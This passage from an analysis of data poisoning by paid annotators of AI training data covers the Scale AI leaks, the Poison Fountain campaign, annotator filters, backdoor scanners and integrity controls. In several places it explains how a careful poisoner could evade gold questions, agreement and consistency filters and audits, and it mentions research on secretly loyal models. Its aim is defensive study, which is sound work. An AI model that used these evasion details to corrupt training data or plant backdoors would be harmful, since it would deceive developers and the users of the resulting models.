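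But spam can make a poisoner harder to find. If honest annotators agree with one another 75% of the time on preference data, detecting someone who reverses 2% of their labels at random takes about 11,600 repeated items, by the earlier calculation. If a fifth of the other annotators start clicking at random, an honest annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague only 70% of the time, and the number of items needed rises to about 20,300.

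The spammers' use of VPNs also matters for security, because removing an annotator protects the data only if that person can't open another account, and these spammers apparently opened new ones easily. *Inc.* also described memos with instructions for staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A spammer can get around such a ban by using a VPN and claiming to live elsewhere, but it still excludes every honest person who admits to living in one of those countries.

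In June 2025, Business Insider revealed the integrity problem when it found that Scale was running client projects through public Google Docs. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the journalists examined 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, which anyone with the link could open. The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot and 700 prompts from a project for xAI. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files.

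An adaptive poisoner could use such files to learn what reviewers reward and which weaknesses the client wants to fix. Editing the files could do more harm. If someone quietly changed a rule in the instructions, honest annotators would follow it and their labels would all move in the same direction, so agreement scores would stay high. Gold questions might expose the change, but only if some of them depended on that rule. Many careful annotators would then suddenly start failing the same questions.

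Some of the files were spreadsheets that listed thousands of contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other documents named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Staff use records like these to help decide whom to trust, so an outsider who could edit them might damage an honest contractor's standing or improve a dishonest one's.

Ticong reports no evidence that anyone altered a file to affect a model. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. Even so, this failure differs from the spam, because better gold questions and more diligent reviewers could have reduced the spam but would not have helped Scale find out who could change the instructions.

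A breach at Mercor revealed a similar gap. In April 2026 the company confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Meta then stopped working with Mercor, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). Both accounts describe exposed data, not altered labels, but an intruder who could change finished labels would bypass any checks on annotators.

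### Sabotage without a financial motive

Spammers and contractors who paste in AI answers want to be paid for less work, whereas the people behind Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, want to damage AI models. They call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes how the campaign asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

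The campaign targets crawlers, not annotation projects. In January, nobody knew how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, some people with this motive may already have inside access, but the claim comes from a single source describing their own group.

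Bonuses and the threat of losing pay would have little effect on someone who believes that sabotage protects humanity. Such a person might even take low-paid annotation work to get access to the data, although there is no sign that Poison Fountain's members have done so.

Press reports are likely to overrepresent crude saboteurs. Both Poison Fountain and Cox's contractor wanted to make models worse in general, which is the easiest kind of sabotage to catch. People with that goal can talk to reporters at little risk, and a public campaign needs the attention. Someone who had planted a backdoor would risk losing it by talking, because the company could then look for it.

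### What stricter screening removes

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a company removes more annotators. It used two real datasets whose creators had identified the spammers and kept their answers. In one, 123 people judged whether 350 items were harmful, and the creators classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, and 40 of them counted as spammers.

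Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three common measures of reliability, including average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators, and removed the lowest-ranked people first. On the harm dataset, the filters classified people most accurately when they removed only the bottom 2–4%, or two to five people. Even if all of them were spammers, at least 14 of the 19 spammers would have remained.

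The filters did worse on the worker survey. No setting classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did, so at every setting, each filter removed at least as many honest people as spammers.

Many of the honest annotators the filters removed simply disagreed with the majority. All three measures were designed for tasks with one correct answer, where an unusual answer is probably a mistake, but on questions of opinion it may be a sincere minority view. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the honest annotators.

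Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked statistically like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. In tests with simulated spammers, all three filters were good at finding random clickers, but most struggled to find those who always gave the most common answer.

Two datasets are a small basis for general rules, and the datasets' creators may have misclassified some people. Fleisig and colleagues also tested only filters that look at the labels. They suggest adding other information, such as working times and questions with verifiable answers. Still, if spammers who make no effort often fall within the normal range, a poisoner who works carefully on nearly everything should fall within it even more often.

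Projects can also screen annotators for consistency. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They counted an annotator as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than a third of their pairs. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts.

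The verdicts moved because inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points higher on average. (The paper's abstract presents this figure as the effect of filtering, but it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.)

Unlike a defender of minority views, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent ratings don't express a real preference, and that a company that keeps them treats noise as human values. Some of their examples are persuasive. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

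But their count of inconsistent pairs also includes some reasonable answers. In four of the seven pairs of harm prompts they examined closely, one prompt was worse than the other, so some difference in the ratings was correct. A filter based on this count could penalise people for noticing that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Without evidence on that question, nobody can say whether the 18.6% of reversed verdicts were corrections or new errors.

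The consistency filter could easily backfire as a defence against poisoning, because it would keep a poisoner whose false ratings are consistent. If 100 people do equal amounts of work and the company drops the 50 least consistent, that poisoner's share of the labels rises from 1% to 2%. A manager who wanted stricter harm labels could also get many of them by adjusting the filter's cut-off, without changing anyone's answer or breaking an obvious rule.

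### No confirmed backdoor, and how little that proves

News coverage appears to contain no confirmed case of a paid annotator planting a backdoor in a commercial model. This offers some reassurance that no dramatic, well-documented attack has happened, since one would probably have attracted attention, but it is much weaker evidence against attacks that succeeded quietly.

For a case to become public, someone has to notice the bad labels or the changed model, trace the problem to a person, conclude that the person acted deliberately, and then tell the public. Let d be the chance that all of this happens for any one poisoner. If there have been N poisoners and their chances are independent, the probability of seeing no public case is:

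P(no public case) = (1 − d)^N

If half of all poisoners became public cases, five poisoners would have only a 3% chance of all staying unknown. But if the chances of the four steps were 20%, 50%, 50% and 20%, only 1% of poisoners would become public cases, and even 300 poisoners would have a 5% chance of leaving no public case. These chances are invented, and one would also expect no cases if there had been no poisoners. The calculation shows only that the lack of a case rules out very little unless companies are good at every step.

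Deliberate sabotage may go unidentified or undisclosed. A vendor that removes someone over the "authenticity" of their work, or lists them under "cheating", has little need to find out whether they also wanted to change the model. Confidentiality also makes disclosure less likely. Cox's sources on the OpenAI projects were anonymous because they weren't permitted to speak to the press, and the saboteur's behaviour became public only because the saboteur described it.

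When Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data, they found that spammers' responses had often been lost. Of the 22 datasets they considered for their study, only two were still available, had several people's answers to each question, and included known spammers' answers. Commercial vendors may keep better records than academics. But if vendors also delete the work of people they remove, a company that later finds a backdoor will have no way to check whether one of those people put it there.

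## Controls that integrity needs beyond quality control

Keeping the work of removed annotators is one of several small changes that would make ordinary quality control more useful against a poisoner.

| Check | What carries over | What does not | Change that serves both purposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening test | Keeps out people who can't or won't do the work | A poisoner can pass honestly and start lying later | Link the result to a verified identity and repeat the test unannounced |
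| Gold questions | Catch people who click at random or reverse most labels | Miss subjects outside the gold set, and annotators may recognise repeated questions | Cover subjects an attacker would target, replace questions often, and have someone other than the vendor keep them |
| Agreement scores | Reveal people who often differ from others | Hide a few bad labels in an average, and say nothing about items with one label | Repeat more items on sensitive subjects and score each subject separately |
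| Aggregation | Outvotes a lone liar | Fails against colluders, and can give a disguised poisoner extra weight | Assign items at random and limit any one person's weight |
| Monitoring of speed and typing | Catches bots and hasty workers | Misses a person who works at a normal pace | Also record skipped items, which can show that someone is choosing their subjects |
| Second review | Catches bad labels that reviewers recognise | Reviewers may take a lie for a mistake | Review some of everyone's work and sort errors by person and subject |
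| Quality filter | Removes many openly harmful examples | Keeps poison that is well written | Run a separate filter for poison and record whose work each filter removes |

The change to gold questions is probably the most valuable. Suppose a company picks ten sensitive subjects, writes five gold questions on each, and requires at least three right answers on every subject. An honest annotator who is 95% accurate would pass all ten subjects 98.8% of the time. A poisoner who reversed every answer on one of them would pass about 0.1% of the time. This takes 50 gold questions per annotator instead of 20, and someone has to keep writing new ones. The check fails if the poisoner's subject isn't among the ten, or if the poisoner biases only their answers to close comparisons.

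A vendor that grades its own annotators has a commercial reason to want high scores, and any of its staff who can see the gold questions could pass them to a colluder. The company could instead mix the gold questions into the work before sending it to the vendor, but the vendor's supervisors could then no longer show annotators exactly which answers they got wrong.

Choosing which subjects to check takes security knowledge, because attackers look for subjects where changing an answer would benefit them most, such as medical advice, elections or refusals of dangerous requests. Quality staff look instead for the subjects on which annotators make the most mistakes.

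### Who does the work, and how much of it

A company can remove all of a poisoner's labels and stop the poisoner from returning only if each account belongs to one known person. Verified identities that carried over between projects would have made it harder for the banned spammers at Scale AI to come back. But identity checks cost money for every recruit, turn away honest people who lack the right documents, and leave the vendor holding personal data that a breach could expose. A poisoner can also rent someone else's verified account or enrol under their own name.

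If each annotator has a lasting identity, the company can limit how many items on a sensitive subject any one person handles. With a limit of c items per person, an attack that needs k bad examples requires at least k/c people. For example, if the limit is 20, an attack that needs 90 bad examples requires at least five people, and a group of five would have to corrupt nearly every item they handled on the subject.

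The limit on items per annotator should be a fixed number, because a percentage gives less protection as the dataset grows. A 1% limit allows each person 20 items on a subject with 2,000 items, but 200 on a subject with 20,000, which would have been more than enough for a lone poisoner in some of the fine-tuning experiments. But a fixed limit requires more annotators as the dataset grows. At 20 items each, 20,000 items would take 1,000 annotators, and few companies could find that many people qualified to judge answers about drug doses.

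Limiting how many examples each person can write on a subject does little against a backdoor whose trigger can appear in examples on any subject. To stop one person from supplying 50 examples containing the trigger, the company would have to limit everyone to 49 examples in total. A dataset of 100,000 written examples would then need more than 2,000 writers.

The company can also limit each vendor's influence by dividing a sensitive subject between two vendors and having each label some of the other's items. The shared items will show whether the two vendors' annotators consistently judge the subject differently, but not which vendor is right. The company has to manage a second contract and pay twice for the shared items. The protection is weaker if both vendors recruit through the same subcontractors.

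The company should also decide who gets which item, because an organiser who controls this can steer a model even if every annotator answers honestly. The company can assign items at random among qualified people and record every item that an annotator skips or the vendor reassigns. Without that record, a vendor could discard answers it disliked and ask someone else. Random assignment may slow delivery and match items to experts less well, and the vendor still chooses who is in the pool.

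### Who can change the data afterwards

Checks on annotators don't stop someone else from editing their labels later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting a saved record, and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. The same rules should cover written instructions, since outsiders could edit the instructions in some of Scale AI's public files.

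Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes". Annotation teams correct many labels for ordinary reasons, and a second approver who sees thousands of corrections will probably stop reading them. A company could require two approvals only for instructions, gold answers and bulk changes. But two approvers can collude, and neither approval nor write-once storage does anything about a label that was false when the annotator submitted it.

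The company also needs a record of who changed what. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise keeping an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision cryptographically, and the agencies specifically include data for RLHF. One common way to make a ledger tamper-evident is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the code before it:

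hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the function that calculates the code. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can tell that the history was altered. The vendor shouldn't hold the only copy, because someone who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate every code. The agencies also advise verifying the database's certificate before each training run and aborting if the check fails.

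A valid signature shows who supplied a label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the label is right. A poisoner's false labels would also carry valid signatures.

Records are most useful after someone discovers an attack. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the malicious training examples. If the ledger shows who supplied those examples, the company can examine the rest of that person's work. To keep such records, the company has to store them, manage signing keys, and protect a detailed file on every worker.

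### How much each example can teach the model

Some training methods limit the influence of every example, so nobody has to identify the bad ones. Trimming and regularisation do this for DPO. NIST also lists differential privacy, which is best known for preventing models from revealing individual records. In its simplest form, it adds enough randomness to training that including or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For k poisoned examples, the factor is at most e^(kε).

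Suppose a model trained on honest data has a 1% chance of acquiring some unwanted behaviour. The guarantee then limits the chance after poisoning as follows:

| ε | 1 poisoned example | 10 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | No limit | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | No limit |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

A smaller ε requires more randomness, which tends to make the model less accurate, a trade-off NIST warns about. The guarantee can be useful against a handful of bad examples, but ε would have to be very small to cover the 50 to 90 that worked in some fine-tuning experiments. The company could treat each annotator's whole contribution as one example, which would protect against a lone poisoner however much they corrupted, but that requires even more randomness.

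Another approach divides the data into separate groups, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If all of one annotator's work goes into the same group, a lone poisoner can corrupt only one vote. With 101 models, a right answer that leads by 80 votes to 21 would survive 29 corrupted groups. But each model learns from only about 1% of the data, and voting is much easier for labels than for long written answers. NIST notes that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed triggers.

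NIST also describes an older method that uses a quality check as a security defense. It excludes any training example that makes the model less accurate when added. This should remove some careless mistakes, but a targeted attack can leave overall accuracy unchanged and so pass the test. Repeating the test for every example would also take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

### Audits of the trained model

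In a behavioural audit, auditors prompt the model and examine its answers. According to NIST, standard performance measures usually reveal attacks that make a model worse at everything, but targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Auditors can improve their chances of finding it by testing the sensitive subjects in several dialects and tones, since some experimental attacks used a dialect or an angry tone as the trigger. These tests take staff time and can't cover every possible trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think behavioural tests are unlikely to find even basic backdoors.

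An internal audit examines the model's parameters and calculations. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, and to respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner uses these signs to produce a ranked list of likely triggers, and it needs no prior information about what the backdoor does.

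Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the model's files, which isn't a problem for a company auditing its own model. But it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, and it may miss other kinds. A model that has become slightly biased towards one product may have no trigger for the scanner to find.

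NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A model might favour a brand because someone poisoned its training data, or because many honest annotators liked the brand. An audit can show that the preference exists, but the company needs its records of who labelled what to investigate the cause.

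### Measuring protection with planted poison

A company can test these controls by attacking itself. It could write wrong but harmless items, such as comparisons that favour an invented brand of tea, and submit them through ordinary annotator accounts. It would keep a private list of these items, count how many the checks caught, and remove them all before training.

If the checks catch all n items, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. A few missed items raise the limit:

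| Items planted | Items missed | Miss rate is probably below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The result applies only to the kinds of poison the company planted. If the 60 items include ten of each of six kinds, the limit for any one kind is 26%, even if the checks catch every item.

The calculation also assumes that each item is a separate test. If one account submits all 60 items, and a reviewer notices one and withdraws the rest, the company has tested its checks against only one poisoner. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such poisoners, it would need to simulate about 60 of them and catch them all.

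Where the items enter the process also matters. If reviewers re-check 2% of the work, they will see only about one of 60 items that arrive through the normal workflow. Putting all 60 directly in the review queue tests whether reviewers recognise poison, but not whether the project as a whole would catch it.

The exercise mainly takes staff time. Reviewers may look harder than usual if they know it is under way. The planted items must be harmless because someone may fail to remove one.

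Banerjee and Aarne propose much larger exercises, in which outside specialists try to poison a company's models. They would work on a copy of the training system, since an attack on a real training run could do irreversible damage. The specialists would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose these advantages in later rounds. This would show how much secrecy and restricted access the defenders need to win. For annotation, a later round could give the attacker a single ordinary account and no inside information.

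### What official and expert advice recommends

Published advice gives more detail on protecting stored data than on managing annotators. The joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and other agencies most directly treats quality as security, listing data quality control among its defences against poisoning. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which announces the guidance, encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Many of these organisations use AI systems that other companies trained, which may explain why the guidance concentrates on buying, storing and checking data.

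Two of the agencies' suggestions are less useful against an adaptive poisoner. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This should help against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned examples, but not much against those that depend on their number, such as Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks. The agencies also say that abrupt changes in a deployed system's data or performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to be ordinary drift. A poisoner who corrupts 2% of their work for months could easily cause changes that look like drift.

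NIST distinguishes more clearly between general damage and targeted attacks. It says that cleaning the training data works better when a fairly large part of it is poisoned, and less well against stealthy attacks. Against targeted attacks, it suggests access controls and records of where data came from, as well as data cleaning. It also notes that poisoning can affect RLHF and that companies may deliberately collect RLHF data from many people.

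Banerjee and Aarne include high quality in their definition of training data integrity, but most of their controls concern storage, provenance and filters. They say that data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI needs extra scrutiny, and that researchers still have to work out how a supplier could prove its data's integrity. They don't propose identity checks for annotators or limits on the share of data one worker can produce. They think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, partly because companies may underestimate the threat from insiders. Annotators write or label much of the post-training data, so this argument also supports stricter controls on their work.

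Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a self-described rough research note that says little about ordinary data quality. It is concerned with attackers who make a powerful AI system secretly loyal to them, and it describes three levels of security:

| Plan | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Audits the trained model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
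| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

In January 2026, the note's author suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C. If so, an insider with access to the deployed model could replace it without touching the training data. Annotators don't normally have that access, so controls on their work would still matter. But a company worried about a determined insider should secure the model first.

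Banerjee and Aarne also suggest splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They accept that this could make the filters worse and gives a lot of power to the few people who know the whole system. Forethought suggests keeping details of audits and filters secret if attackers would otherwise gain a strong advantage by practising against them.

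### The food-defence precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) requires larger food companies to write a separate food defence plan against deliberate contamination. One commenter objected that companies already had food safety plans and that an attack intended to harm large numbers of people was unlikely. The FDA agreed that the likelihood was low, but replied that the two plans protect different points in the process.

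Its example is a tank of syrup. A food safety analysis would cover problems such as contaminated ingredients or inadequate heating, and would probably give no reason to control the step where the syrup sits in the tank. A food defence assessment covers whether someone could reach the tank, contaminate it and harm many people. The equivalent in annotation is a subject on which honest annotators rarely make mistakes. Quality staff have little reason to watch it, but a poisoner might target it.

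The FDA was most concerned about insiders. In 2013, a contract employee at a Japanese frozen-food company contaminated several products with a pesticide. At least 2,843 people became mildly ill, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages. The FDA's shorter summary, *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, points out that a fence around a factory doesn't protect particular points inside it from an employee. An entrance test for annotators likewise doesn't protect the data from an annotator who has passed it.

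The FDA leaves adulteration for profit to its ordinary food safety rules. Annotation companies could similarly use quality control against cheating and a separate plan against poisoning. The two plans could share information, just as the FDA lets companies use existing records instead of creating duplicates.

It also tells companies to assess each weak point as if existing safeguards, such as locks, were absent, and only then to decide whether those safeguards are enough. An annotation company could likewise list the subjects that a poisoner would gain most from changing if there were no checks, and then see which of them its gold questions cover. If it started from the gold questions, it could easily overlook the subjects they don't cover.

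The comparison with food has limits. Contaminated food can make people ill quickly, which gives investigators a reason to look for the cause, whereas a slightly biased model may never attract attention. But the FDA says that most food defence measures don't lend themselves to scientific validation, while annotation companies can test at least some of their own defences by planting poisoned data.

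### Where to spend the money

The FDA couldn't estimate how many attacks its rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. The rule would have to prevent 28 to 48 attacks a year if they were like those that had already happened in the United States, or one every 270 to 460 years if they were terrorist attacks that killed thousands.

A company can do the same for integrity controls. Suppose, for illustration, that they cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of a successful attack. If an attack would do $10 million of harm, the controls are worth buying only if the chance of a successful attack without them is at least 40% a year. If it would do $1 billion of harm, a chance of 0.4% is enough. It therefore makes sense to apply the most expensive controls to the most sensitive subjects. The FDA made a similar choice when it exempted very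 small businesses, because covering them would have almost tripled the rule's cost and extended it to only another 2–3% of the packaged food market.

The case for spending on quality control first is that the company gets better data even if nobody attacks it. Records of who labelled what help to trace both careless and deliberate errors, and deliberate errors are easier to see when there are fewer careless ones. Good checks also slow attacks, because a poisoner has to do a lot of honest work to hide each bad label. But the company pays for that work, so the poisoner loses time and risks exposure rather than losing money.

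High accuracy scores can give false assurance. A manager who sees 98% accuracy may decide that the project doesn't need separate security controls, although a poisoner can achieve the same score. A good record can also directly reduce protection, because vendors have a reason to review trusted annotators less.

Suppose a company re-checks 20% of new annotators' work and 2% of trusted annotators' work. A poisoner submits 90 bad labels, all on a sensitive subject that makes up 2% of the project. The chance that reviewers recognise at least one of them depends on the policy:

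| Share of items re-checked | Reviewers recognise 1 bad label in 20 | Reviewers recognise half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, as for new annotators | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 2%, as for trusted annotators | 9% | 60% |
| 5.6%, for everyone | 22% | 92% |
| Half of the sensitive subject, for everyone | 90% | Over 99.9% |

If new annotators do a fifth of the work, re-checking 5.6% of everyone's items takes as many reviews as the original policy. Checking everyone at the same rate makes a trusted annotator who poisons data easier to catch, but it leaves new annotators, who probably make more honest mistakes, with much less review.

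Re-checking half of the items on the sensitive subject would do far better, and would add reviews equal to only about 1% of the project's items. A company with a serious spam problem should probably fix that first, because spam hides poison and damages the data even without an attack. A company whose data quality is already good would gain more from the targeted reviews than from another small improvement in average accuracy, if it has correctly guessed which subjects an attacker would choose.
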